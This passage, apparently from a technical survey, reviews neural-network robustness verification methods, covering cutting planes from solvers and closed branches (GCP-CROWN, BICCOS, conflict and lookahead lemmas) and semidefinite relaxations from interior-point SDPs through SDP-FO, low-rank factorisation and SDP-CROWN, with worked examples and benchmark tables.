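Zhang and colleagues noticed that specialised verifiers timed out on some problems that a general mixed-integer solver could solve quickly, sometimes without branching. The solver's bounds were slow to compute but its cuts were strong, so they used the solver only to generate cuts.

The solver, CPLEX, runs on the CPU with branching turned off, in a separate process for each rival class. (Gurobi is usually faster on these problems but cannot export its cuts.) Branch and bound runs on the GPU without waiting for CPLEX. At each iteration, it collects any new cuts CPLEX has found and uses them for the remaining subproblems. CPLEX works only on the original problem, so its cuts are valid in every branch. If it finds none in time, the verifier behaves like β-CROWN.

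The cuts improve over time, so the verifier handles the easier cases first. It starts with the rival class closest to a proof and takes the open subproblems with the highest lower bounds first. Most verifiers start with the subproblem that has the lowest lower bound, which here would create many new subproblems before strong cuts are available.

The main test used the Base, Wide and Deep CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier sections, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts. Figures for the earlier verifiers come from the literature, so the hardware differs.

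| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 309 s; 38,239; 7% | 166 s; 11,214; 4% | 10.5 s; 368; 0% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |
| Gurobi MIP with α-CROWN intermediate bounds | 336 s; 8,523; 3% | 204 s; 2,030; 0% | 77 s; 1,364; 0% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s; 2,581; 0% | 3.0 s; 2,095; 0% | 3.9 s; 111; 0% |

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve all 300 properties. On the Base network, β-CROWN's average time was 29 times as long as GCP-CROWN's, but the gain on a typical property was smaller, because three timeouts of 3,600 seconds each contributed 108 seconds to β-CROWN's 118-second average. Cuts let GCP-CROWN solve a few very hard properties and changed little on the rest.

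The harder oval21 benchmark has 30 properties, at most 27 of which can be true. The best tools in the 2021 competition verified 11, and MN-BaB verified 10. Gurobi with α-CROWN's intermediate bounds verified 15, and GCP-CROWN verified 23 (22 according to the paper's text). On a benchmark of residual networks, GCP-CROWN verified 63 of 72 properties, and the best competitor verified 58.

Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts for the 39 oval21 properties that bound propagation alone could not prove. CPLEX supplied 1,683 cuts per property on average. Before any branching, the cuts raised the mean lower bound by 0.51 from −2.54 and proved only four of the properties, so their main benefit was to shorten the search. Of the 65,647 cuts, 99.5% involved more than one layer, and all involved at least one indicator z. Constraints like kPoly's, which involve only the inputs and outputs of one layer,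 could not have expressed any of these cuts directly.

The method has two weaknesses. CPLEX is too slow to produce any cuts on large networks. Zhou and colleagues point out in the Clip-and-Verify paper that cuts tighten the output bound but do not directly improve the intermediate bounds.

### BICCOS: cuts from closed branches

A verifier can derive cuts from what it has already proved during branch and bound. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix et al., 2025) introduces BICCOS, which turns each closed branch into a linear inequality and needs no mixed-integer solver.

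Suppose a branch fixes some neurons as on and others as off, and its lower bound is positive. No counterexample can have that combination of phases. The corresponding cut is

(sum of z over the neurons fixed on) − (sum of z over the neurons fixed off) ≤ (number fixed on) − 1.

For a closed branch with neurons 1 and 2 on and neuron 3 off, the cut is z₁ + z₂ − z₃ ≤ 1. The branch's own combination, (1, 1, 0), gives 2 and violates the cut. The other seven on/off combinations give at most 1 and satisfy it. The cut tightens the relaxation by also removing fractional points such as (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), where the left side is 1.6.

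Unlike all the earlier cuts, these can remove combinations that real inputs produce, and (1, 1, 0) may well be one. The verifier has shown only that the output is positive for any such inputs. The computed bound can therefore be higher than the network's true minimum if that minimum is positive. A positive bound still proves that no counterexample exists, because every counterexample would satisfy every cut.

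Unmodified, the cuts don't help in the search tree that produced them, because any two branches fix some neuron to opposite phases. In the half of the tree where neuron 1 is off, for example, z₁ = 0 and the cut becomes z₂ − z₃ ≤ 1, which always holds. A cut can help in another branch only if it leaves out the neuron on which the two branches differ.

BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut:

1. Score each split on the branch by how much it raised the lower bound.
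2. Keep every split whose multiplier is positive. Among the others, drop those with the lowest scores (the experiments used a setting of 50%).
3. Recompute the bound with only the remaining splits. If it is still high enough for a proof, those splits give a shorter, stronger cut.

The recomputation is needed even when a split's multiplier is zero, because the split also replaced the neuron's triangle with a line, and the bound may depend on that change. BICCOS then merges pairs of cuts where it can. For example, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0 sum to 2z₁ ≤ 1, so neuron 1 must be off.

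If the three-neuron branch closes without the split on neuron 1, the cut shortens to z₂ ≤ z₃. It now applies in the other half of the tree, before the verifier has split neuron 2 or 3 there. Suppose that both neurons have pre-activations between −1 and 1, and that both outputs have coefficient −1. With a price β between 0 and 1 on the cut, the formula for π gives their joint contribution as

−½(1 − β)(v₂ + 1) − ½(1 + β)(v₃ + 1).

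The cut's multiplier β shifts weight from neuron 2's upper line to neuron 3's. At v₂ = 1 and v₃ = −1, where neuron 2 is on and neuron 3 is off, the contribution rises from −1 without the cut to 0 at β = 1.

BICCOS changes the search in two ways to find cuts that involve few neurons. It explores the tree breadth-first, so that branches close with few splits. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow trees that split different neurons, and a cut from one tree can be useful in another even without being shortened. It then keeps only the tree it expanded most often. Zhou, Brix and colleagues also adapted the GCP-CROWN recursion to neurons that a branch has already fixed. A neuron fixed as on adds the constant βq and one fixed as off adds nothing, so all subproblems can share one list of cuts.

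### How much the inferred cuts gain

The table shows the percentage of 200 images verified on each of five networks. "Basic" BICCOS uses only shortened cuts from its own tree. "Automatic" BICCOS adds the shallow trees, CPLEX's cuts or both, depending on problem size. The ceiling is the percentage of images on which an attack found no adversarial example. β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS ran on the same hardware, with 200 seconds per image.

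| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, basic | BICCOS, automatic | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 44.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 41.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 37.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 38.0 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 |

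On the MNIST network, basic BICCOS verified every image that the attack failed to break. On the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, CPLEX's cuts were slightly better than inferred ones, and using both was better than using either alone. The pattern was stronger on the oval22 benchmark, where basic BICCOS verified 22 of the 30 properties, GCP-CROWN 25 and the combination 26.

Inferred cuts matter most where CPLEX fails to produce any, as on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, whose networks have between 14 and 32 million parameters. BICCOS verified 125 and 140 properties on these benchmarks, respectively, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN, using only about 150 cuts per property.

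The shallow trees contributed little, although Zhou, Brix and colleagues write that the trees significantly improve performance. In their ablation, adding the trees to basic BICCOS never raised the share of verified instances by more than half a percentage point, and on several benchmarks the share fell slightly. Most of the gain must therefore come from the shortened cuts, and from CPLEX's cuts where they are available.

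### Partial multi-neuron relaxation

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use joint constraints in the style of kPoly without computing them for every group of neurons. They select only two or three neurons from one layer each time. To choose them, they adapt a branching heuristic, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting is one whose own relaxation is too loose.

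For the chosen neurons, the method fixes the left side of each constraint and then looks for the smallest valid right side:

Σ ε(y − wv) ≤ d.

Each ε is −1, 0 or 1, and w is the slope of one of the neuron's bounding lines. The groups stay small because the number of sign patterns with at least two nonzero entries grows quickly, from four for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. Finding d means maximising the left side over the network, which is another bounding problem, so a dual solver can optimise the multipliers and stop at any time with a valid d. To tighten d further, the method repeats the calculation for each combination of the chosen neurons' phases and keeps the loosest result.

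In the two-neuron example, the upper lines have slope 1/2. With ε = 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, the left side is y₁ − y₂ − x. Its maximum over the separate triangles is 1/2, so a constraint with d = 1/2 excludes nothing. When the phases are fixed, the left side is 0 in every combination, so d = 0 and the constraint is the missing cut y₁ − y₂ ≤ x.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou as a single tightening step before branching, with Gurobi solving the final linear programs. They tested it on 344 robustness queries for small MNIST networks with various activations. Marabou solved 202 queries without the new step and 301 with it. Much of this improvement came from one network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, where the count rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. A version that computes joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94 of the 344 queries, mostly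 because it ran out of time, although it did best on one of the six networks. The experiments support computing joint constraints for a few chosen groups of neurons rather than for all of them, but they did not include GPU verifiers or large networks.

### Boolean cuts from conflicts and lookahead

BICCOS finds the unnecessary splits in a closed branch by trial, while Marabou's method, PICID, identifies them from a proof. According to *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), PICID isolates the splits responsible for the contradiction by using the Farkas vector that certifies a subproblem as infeasible. The result is a Boolean cut, a set of phases that cannot all occur together in a counterexample.

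A satisfiability (SAT) solver can store such cuts, discard any subproblem that violates one, and fix a neuron's phase when the cuts leave only one option. If the same cut is written as a linear inequality on z, it can also raise a bound before the search has split any of the neurons involved. Zhou, Brix and colleagues give this as the main difference between BICCOS and verifiers built on SAT techniques.

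BICCOS and PICID derive constraints only after a branch closes. Davis and Wu look for similar constraints before the search starts. Their method fixes each unstable neuron first as on and then as off, and runs one quick bounding pass each time. If one phase is impossible, the neuron must have the other phase everywhere. If fixing one neuron forces another into a single phase, the method records that implication.

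The implications then help shorten cuts. Suppose the verifier has the cut z₁ + z₂ − z₃ ≤ 1 and the implication that neuron 2 is on whenever neuron 1 is on. The condition on neuron 2 is redundant, and the cut becomes z₁ ≤ z₃. If the implications are not enough, the method fixes the cut's phases one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most, and stops as soon as a bounding pass finds a contradiction. The phases fixed up to that point form the shorter cut.

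In Marabou, this raised the number of properties proved from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu, from 102 to 137 on MNIST and from 242 to 266 on a language-processing benchmark. On the language-processing benchmark, Marabou also found 21 fewer counterexamples, probably because the new facts changed the order of the search. The gains were smaller in α,β-CROWN, which already used BICCOS and proved one to four more properties on each of four image benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

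Learned cuts can also carry over from one property to the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) reuses them when the new query has the same network, and its input set and set of forbidden outputs both lie inside those of the old query. A combination of phases that contained no counterexample in the old query cannot contain one in the new one. In a search for the largest safe ε around an image, cuts from a failed proof at ε = 0.04 remain valid at 0.02, but cuts from 0.02 may be wrong at 0.04. Reusing cuts this way made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast on sequences of related queries.

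## Semidefinite relaxations: from interior-point solvers to bound propagation

A semidefinite relaxation adds a variable for every product of two activations, which lets it relate all pairs of neurons at once, while linear joint constraints link only the groups of neurons that a verifier has chosen or found cuts for. The semidefinite relaxation can be much tighter than the triangle relaxation, but its size grows with the square of the number of neurons. Later work has made it faster with a first-order dual solver, a factorisation of the matrix of products, and a closed-form bound that fits into bound propagation.

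### Products of activations as matrix entries

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of the ReLU. The equation y = max(0, v) is equivalent to three constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ v
- y(y − v) = 0

The last constraint makes y equal to either 0 or v, and the other two make it the larger of these. The range l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

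Let w be the vector containing 1, the inputs and all the post-activations. The relaxation replaces wwᵀ with a matrix P, so each product of two variables becomes an entry of P and every constraint above is linear in those entries. A matrix has the form wwᵀ, with 1 as the first entry of w, exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and its rank is one. The relaxation drops the rank condition, which is the only nonconvex one. This leaves a semidefinite program (SDP), which has a linear objective and linear constraints on a positive semidefinite matrix.

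One way to understand P is as a table of averages. For any positive semidefinite matrix with corner entry 1, some probability distribution has the first row as its means and the other entries as its average products. The relaxation therefore requires y(y − v) = 0 only on average, but this still limits y. Since

(2y − v)² = v² + 4y(y − v),

the average of (2y − v)² equals V, the value that P gives to v². A mean is never larger than the square root of the average square, so

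y ≤ (v + √V)/2.

In the running example, where y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and p = 0.25 + x₂ − y, the triangle relaxation reached −0.25 at x = (1, 0) with y = 1/2. In the semidefinite relaxation, the constraints xᵢ² ≤ xᵢ force the inputs to have zero variance at that point, so V = 0 and y can't exceed 0. The semidefinite relaxation reaches its minimum near x = (0.854, 0.146) with y = 0.354, where p = 0.75 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.043. This bound is below the true minimum of 0.25 but still positive, so it proves the property without a cut or a split.

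### What the relaxation gains and what it misses

For a single neuron, the triangle is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation. If v lies between −1 and 3, the range constraint allows V = 3 at v = 0, so y can be as large as 0.87. The triangle limits y to 0.75 at the same point. Later semidefinite verifiers therefore add the triangle's upper side as a constraint.

The semidefinite relaxation improves on the triangle relaxation when many neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues bound the sum of the outputs of m neurons from above, where the neurons share d inputs between −1 and 1 and each weight is −1 or 1 at random. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of at least md/2, while the semidefinite relaxation gives, with high probability, at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). When m = d, the ratio of the two bounds grows like √d. The semidefinite bound is smaller because its matrix constraint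 captures the fact that a single input cannot push all the pre-activations to the ends of their ranges at once.

The semidefinite relaxation still doesn't capture some dependencies between neurons. The previous section's two-neuron example had y₁ = max(0, x), y₂ = max(0, −x) and p = 0.25 + x − y₁ + y₂, which is always 0.25. The semidefinite lower bound on p is −0.25, the same as the triangle relaxation's. Both outputs depend on x, but no constraint directly limits the matrix entry for y₁y₂, so the relaxation still allows y₁ = 1/2 and y₂ = 0 at x = 0.

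Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three fully connected MNIST networks, using 1,000 test images and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The first two columns of results are upper bounds on the robust error, and the last is the error under a PGD attack.

| Training | LP | SDP | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a bound for the gradient | 97% | 20% | 15% |
| Wong and Kolter's LP-based method | 22% | 20% | 18% |
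| Adversarial | 100% | 18% | 9% |

The semidefinite relaxation was tighter even on the network trained to minimise an LP-based bound. Tighter intermediate bounds would probably have improved the LP result for the adversarially trained network, which has three hidden layers, because both methods computed these bounds with interval arithmetic. The SDP also depends on them, and without the range constraints on the hidden layers, the SDP left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

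Existing theory about when such relaxations are exact covers only simple networks. In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) study a stronger relaxation that also includes products of up to four variables. They prove it exact for networks with one hidden layer in which each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron, under further conditions on the shared inputs and the objective. A fully connected layer with three or more unstable neurons does not meet the condition on sharing.

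### Interior-point solving

Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image for the SDP and 5 for the LP on a four-core CPU. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) report that an interior-point method needs on the order of n⁶ time and n⁴ memory for a network with n neurons. They estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

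Researchers reduce this by replacing P with several smaller matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, that must agree where they overlap. This is possible because the constraints only involve products within one layer or between neighbouring layers. Others add cuts by multiplying two valid linear inequalities. In the two-neuron example, y₁ − x and y₂ + x are both non-negative, so their product must be too.

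*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas and solves one program for all the rival classes instead of one per class. It adds a 0–1 variable for each rival, exactly one of which equals 1, and minimises the correct class's score minus the selected rival's. The products of these variables with the activations become further matrix entries. The method also removes stable neurons. An "on" neuron becomes a linear expression in earlier layers, which creates products between non-neighbouring layers that the method replaces with linear bounds. These changes shrink the matrices but loosen the relaxation.

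The table shows how many correctly classified images were certified and the mean time per image, using the commercial solver MOSEK on a 64-core machine.

| Network | Layer-wise, one program per class | The same with 10% of the product cuts | One program for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 9x100 | 41 of 96; 559 s | 41 of 96; 3,699 s | 25 of 96; 5,896 s |
| MNIST 9x200 | 56 of 100; 906 s | 56 of 100; 12,184 s | 71 of 100; 5,054 s |
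| CIFAR-100 network | –; 72,136 s | –; 92,776 s | 121 of 139; 2,091 s |

With 100 classes, the single program is clearly better, although the two older times come from one image each. With ten classes, the plain layer-wise method is 5 to 10 times as fast, and on 9x100 it also certifies more images. The CIFAR-100 result is for changes of only 0.001 per pixel. Even with these improvements, certifying one image takes 30 to 100 minutes, on fully connected networks far smaller than those that bound propagation handles.

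### SDP-FO: an eigenvalue penalty in the dual

The dual of the relaxation has one multiplier per constraint, so its size grows only linearly with the number of neurons. In the running example, put a price γ on y(y − v) ≤ 0 and γ/2 on each constraint xᵢ² ≤ xᵢ. The Lagrangian is then a convex quadratic function of x₁, x₂ and y, and its minimum is

0.75 − 1/(2γ) − γ/4.

Any γ strictly between 1 and 2 makes this positive and so proves the property. The best choice, γ = √2, gives the relaxation's minimum of 0.043.

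Most choices of multipliers don't give a convex quadratic, and an unconstrained minimum would then be minus infinity. A standard dual solver would have to keep a large matrix positive semidefinite, which takes an expensive projection after every step. Dathathri and colleagues avoid the projection by using the activations' known ranges. After they rescale every activation to lie between −1 and 1, the Lagrangian has the form c + ½wᵀMw, where w contains 1 and the activations, and c and M depend on the multipliers. Take a number κᵢ ≥ 0 for each entry of w, and let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of M + diag(κ), or 0 if that eigenvalue is positive. Adding κᵢ − μ to each diagonal entry of M makes it positive semidefinite. Since every wᵢ² is at most 1, the Lagrangian is at least

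c − ½ Σᵢ (κᵢ − μ).

A negative eigenvalue therefore lowers the bound but does not invalidate it. The only remaining constraints are that the multipliers and κ are non-negative. (The paper maximises a violation instead of minimising an output, so its signs are reversed.)

The solver, SDP-FO, runs as follows:

1. Compute intermediate bounds with CROWN and rescale the activations.
2. Find an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue with the Lanczos method, which only needs products of M with vectors. Automatic differentiation computes each product with a few passes through the network, without storing M.
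3. Treat the eigenvector as fixed, compute the gradient of the bound, and take a step with Adam or a similar rule. Reset negative multipliers to zero, and return to step 2.
4. Before reporting a bound, compute the smallest eigenvalue exactly.

The final exact eigenvalue calculation is necessary because Lanczos approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so an unconverged estimate makes the bound too high. On a large convolutional network, Lanczos took 0.2 seconds per iteration, while the exact calculation took 5 minutes. With the exact eigenvalue, the bound is valid whenever the optimization stops.

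Dathathri and colleagues tested SDP-FO on networks with ordinary or adversarial training, none of them trained for verification. The figures are percentages of 500 test images, with changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The interior-point figure comes from the 2018 experiments. The ceiling is the accuracy under a PGD attack.

| Network | LP | Interior-point SDP | SDP-FO | Ceiling |
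|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP-Adv | 26.6 | 82 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 0.4 | – | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 5.8 | – | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 2.2 | – | 32.8 | 64.0 |

SDP-FO beat the interior-point solver on MLP-Adv because its intermediate bounds came from CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. When the two solved the same relaxation, SDP-FO's bounds were slightly worse. On a P100 GPU, SDP-FO took up to 15 minutes per image on the fully connected networks and up to 3 hours on the convolutional ones.

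The gap to the ceiling was much larger on CNN-B-Adv (about 20,000 activations) than on CNN-A-Mix (about 10,000). Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap grew further on larger networks, so linear memory use alone is not enough to make the method scale. β-CROWN, which branches on the triangle relaxation, later did better on both CIFAR-10 networks, with 42.5% on CNN-A-Mix and 47.5% on CNN-B-Adv.

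The semidefinite approach has another advantage when the property is quadratic, because the objective needs no further relaxation. Dathathri and colleagues used SDP-FO to verify the decoder of a variational autoencoder, the part that turns a short code into an image. The property to be proved was that the image's squared error stays below a limit when the code changes slightly. SDP-FO verified half of the test cases for changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

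### Low-rank factorisation and why it needs a certificate

A primal solver can also avoid storing the full matrix. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, write P as UUᵀ, where U has one row per variable and r columns. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the solver doesn't need to enforce positive semidefiniteness separately. The number of unknowns also falls from about n²/2 to about nr. In their experiments, r was at most 10.

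Two columns are enough for the running example. The number 1 becomes the pair (1, 0), and the relaxation's minimiser is

x₁ = (0.854, 0.354), x₂ = (0.146, 0.354), y = (0.354, 0.354).

The first number in each pair is the variable's mean, and the dot product of two variables' pairs is their entry in P. With one column, each variable would be a single number, and this would be the original verification problem. Adding columns loosens the relaxation until it becomes the ordinary SDP at r = n + 1.

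As with other primal methods, the value of p at a feasible U is not by itself a proven bound. Every real input of the network gives a feasible U with one column. In the running example, a solver that stopped at such a point would report at least 0.25, while the relaxation guarantees only 0.043. The factorised problem is also nonconvex, so a solver may converge to a local minimum that is not global.

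Chiu and Zhang take the certificate from the dual. General-purpose nonlinear solvers such as Knitro return multipliers together with the primal point. If S is the matrix that these multipliers define and z₀ is their constant term, then

z₀ + R² · min(0, smallest eigenvalue of S)

is a valid lower bound, where R² is a limit on the sum of P's diagonal entries. This is essentially the eigenvalue penalty of SDP-FO. If S has no negative eigenvalue and the bound equals the primal value, the factorised solution is optimal for the full SDP. If S has a negative eigenvalue, its eigenvector gives a direction in which the solver can improve after adding a column to U. The guarantee requires that the solver doesn't get stuck with a neuron exactly at the ReLU's corner.

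Tests of the low-rank method used adversarially trained networks from Salman and colleagues' study, with perturbations limited by their Euclidean norm over the whole image rather than pixel by pixel. On one network, 77.4% of test images survived a PGD attack. LP-based methods certified 20.9%, and α,β-CROWN certified 67.2% before reaching its time limit. The low-rank method certified 76.2% with the help of intermediate bounds from bound propagation.

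### The doubly non-negative relaxation

In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) apply the same factorisation to a tighter relaxation. This relaxation represents each neuron by two non-negative variables, y and y − v, and requires the matrix to be "doubly non-negative", meaning that it is positive semidefinite and all its entries are non-negative.

The extra condition repairs the two-neuron example. Using the ReLU equations y₁(y₁ − x) = 0 and y₂(y₂ + x) = 0, the square of y₁ − y₂ − x expands to

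(y₁ − y₂ − x)² = −y₁y₂ − (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x).

Both products on the right must now be non-negative, so the right side is at most 0. The left side is a square, which positive semidefiniteness keeps non-negative. Both sides must therefore be zero, which gives y₁ − y₂ = x and the exact bound of 0.25. Multi-neuron linear methods require choosing this pair of neurons and computing a convex hull, but the semidefinite relaxation requires neither step.

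Certification is harder than for the ordinary SDP. Many non-negativity constraints hold with equality at the solution, so the optimal multipliers are not unique. The solver returns one set, and its matrix S may have a negative eigenvalue even when another set would prove optimality. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all the multipliers compatible with the solution for those that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of S. If that eigenvalue reaches zero, the solution is globally optimal.

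With two columns, the factorised relaxation matched the exact mixed-integer solution in 95% of queries on random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. On wider and deeper networks, it reached the doubly non-negative optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture, while the ordinary SDP became steadily looser as the networks grew. The certificate never accepted a suboptimal solution.

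These networks are still very small and have untrained weights, and the certificate search is itself an SDP as large as the one the factorisation was meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues used an interior-point solver for it and left a scalable version to future work. They note that the search can stop at the first multipliers that make S positive semidefinite. Until a faster search exists, the method shows how tight the relaxation is but does not give a fast way to prove bounds with it.

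### SDP-CROWN: one multiplier per layer

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu and colleagues derive a formula from the semidefinite dual of a single layer and apply it within the backward recursion of α-CROWN, instead of solving an SDP for the whole network.

Suppose a layer's pre-activations v lie in a ball with centre v̂ and radius ρ, and the recursion needs a linear lower bound gᵀv + h on cᵀmax(0, v). For any slopes g and any λ > 0, a valid offset is

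h = −½ [ λ(ρ² − ‖v̂‖²) + Σᵢ φᵢ²/λ ], with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λv̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λv̂ᵢ, 0).

The formula is easy to check by Lagrangian duality. With a multiplier λ/2 on the constraint ‖v − v̂‖² ≤ ρ², the Lagrangian splits into one problem per neuron, whose objective is one parabola for vᵢ ≥ 0 and another for vᵢ ≤ 0. The term −φᵢ²/(2λ) is the lower of their two minima.

The verifier takes the slopes g from α-CROWN and replaces only the offset, so it needs one additional number, λ, per layer. A full semidefinite relaxation needs about n² numbers for a layer of n neurons.

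A layer of 100 neurons shows why the method helps most with Euclidean perturbations. Let v range over the ball of radius 1 around zero, and let the objective be minus the sum of the neurons' outputs. CROWN encloses the ball in the box where each vᵢ lies between −1 and 1, and bounds each output above by (vᵢ + 1)/2. This gives slopes of −1/2 and an offset of −50. With the same slopes and λ = 5, SDP-CROWN's offset is −5. The linear part contributes −5 over the ball, so the lower bound is −55 for CROWN and −10 for SDP-CROWN, and −10 is the exact minimum. For n neurons, SDP-CROWN's offset is smaller in magnitude by a factor of √n, which Chiu and colleagues prove is the largest possible improvement.

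If v ranged over the whole box, the true minimum would be −100, and CROWN's linear bounds would already attain it. The new formula gives a tighter bound over the Euclidean ball because the ball's single quadratic constraint prevents the pre-activations from all being large at once, which the box allows.

The largest test was a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, too large for traditional SDP solvers. For Euclidean changes of up to 8/255, α-CROWN verified 2.5% of the images, β-CROWN 5% and BICCOS 6%. SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. But even a crude method that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants (the most each layer can stretch a distance) verified 47.5%. The network's training had kept these constants small, which also helps SDP-CROWN.

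### Affine-image SDP-CROWN

On networks without such training, SDP-CROWN can be weaker than cutting-plane methods. In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues traced the looseness of bound propagation to two sources. Geometric loss arises when a verifier encloses the possible pre-activations in a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when it considers only some of the linear bounds valid on that set. For a single layer, α-CROWN's loss is purely geometric. SDP-CROWN reduces the geometric loss, but it keeps α-CROWN's slopes, and a better offset may not exist for those slopes.

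The geometric loss comes from the weight matrix, which generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in another ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. For example, let x lie in the unit disc, with

v₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and v₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂.

The difference v₁ − v₂ is 0.2x₂, so it never exceeds 0.2. SDP-CROWN's enclosure is a disc of radius √2, which allows a difference of 2. The new method keeps the relation v = Wx + b as a constraint, so when the input set is a ball, it describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. It also optimises the slopes freely.

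The semidefinite dual for this set has one multiplier λᵢ per neuron and requires a number σ that is at least the largest eigenvalue of

M = D Wᵀ diag(λ) W D,

where the diagonal matrix D contains the half-widths of the ellipsoid for x. A larger σ lowers the bound, so the verifier needs a close upper limit on this eigenvalue. Enforcing the condition exactly means handling a dense semidefinite constraint at every step. SDP-CROWN in effect used the largest λᵢ times the squared spectral norm of WD, which ignores most of the structure of W.

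The replacement uses scaled diagonal dominance. For any positive numbers lᵢ, the largest eigenvalue of M is at most the largest value over i of

Mᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (lⱼ/lᵢ)·|Mᵢⱼ|.

The matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) has a largest eigenvalue of about 4.30. With l₁ = l₂, the two sums are 5 and 2, so the upper bound is 5. With l₁ = 3 and l₂ = 1, they are 4.33 and 4, so the upper bound is 4.33. The verifier tunes l by gradient ascent together with the other multipliers. Unlike an unconverged Lanczos estimate, the bound is never below the largest eigenvalue. The bound is looser when positive and negative entries would cancel, because the formula uses absolute values.

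In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact in M only if some filter position covers both, so most entries of M are zero and the GPU code computes only the rest. The method also works in β-CROWN's branch and bound, where the verifier keeps λ and l at the values found for the original problem, so it computes this part of the bound, the most computationally demanding, only once.

The table shows the percentage of images verified under Euclidean perturbations on five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. In these tests, the verifier applied the new constraint only to the first layer. "B&B" means branch and bound, limited to 150 seconds per image.

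| Network | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with B&B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

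The new method improved verified accuracy over the best earlier method on each network by 17 to 57.5 percentage points without branching and by 27 to 63.5 with it. The paper's abstract gives these gains with a per cent sign, but they are not relative improvements. The new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image without branching and 7 to 49 with it, while BICCOS took 104 to 147. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, where the older enclosure was already nearly tight, the version without branching improved on SDP-CROWN by 2 to 11.5 points.
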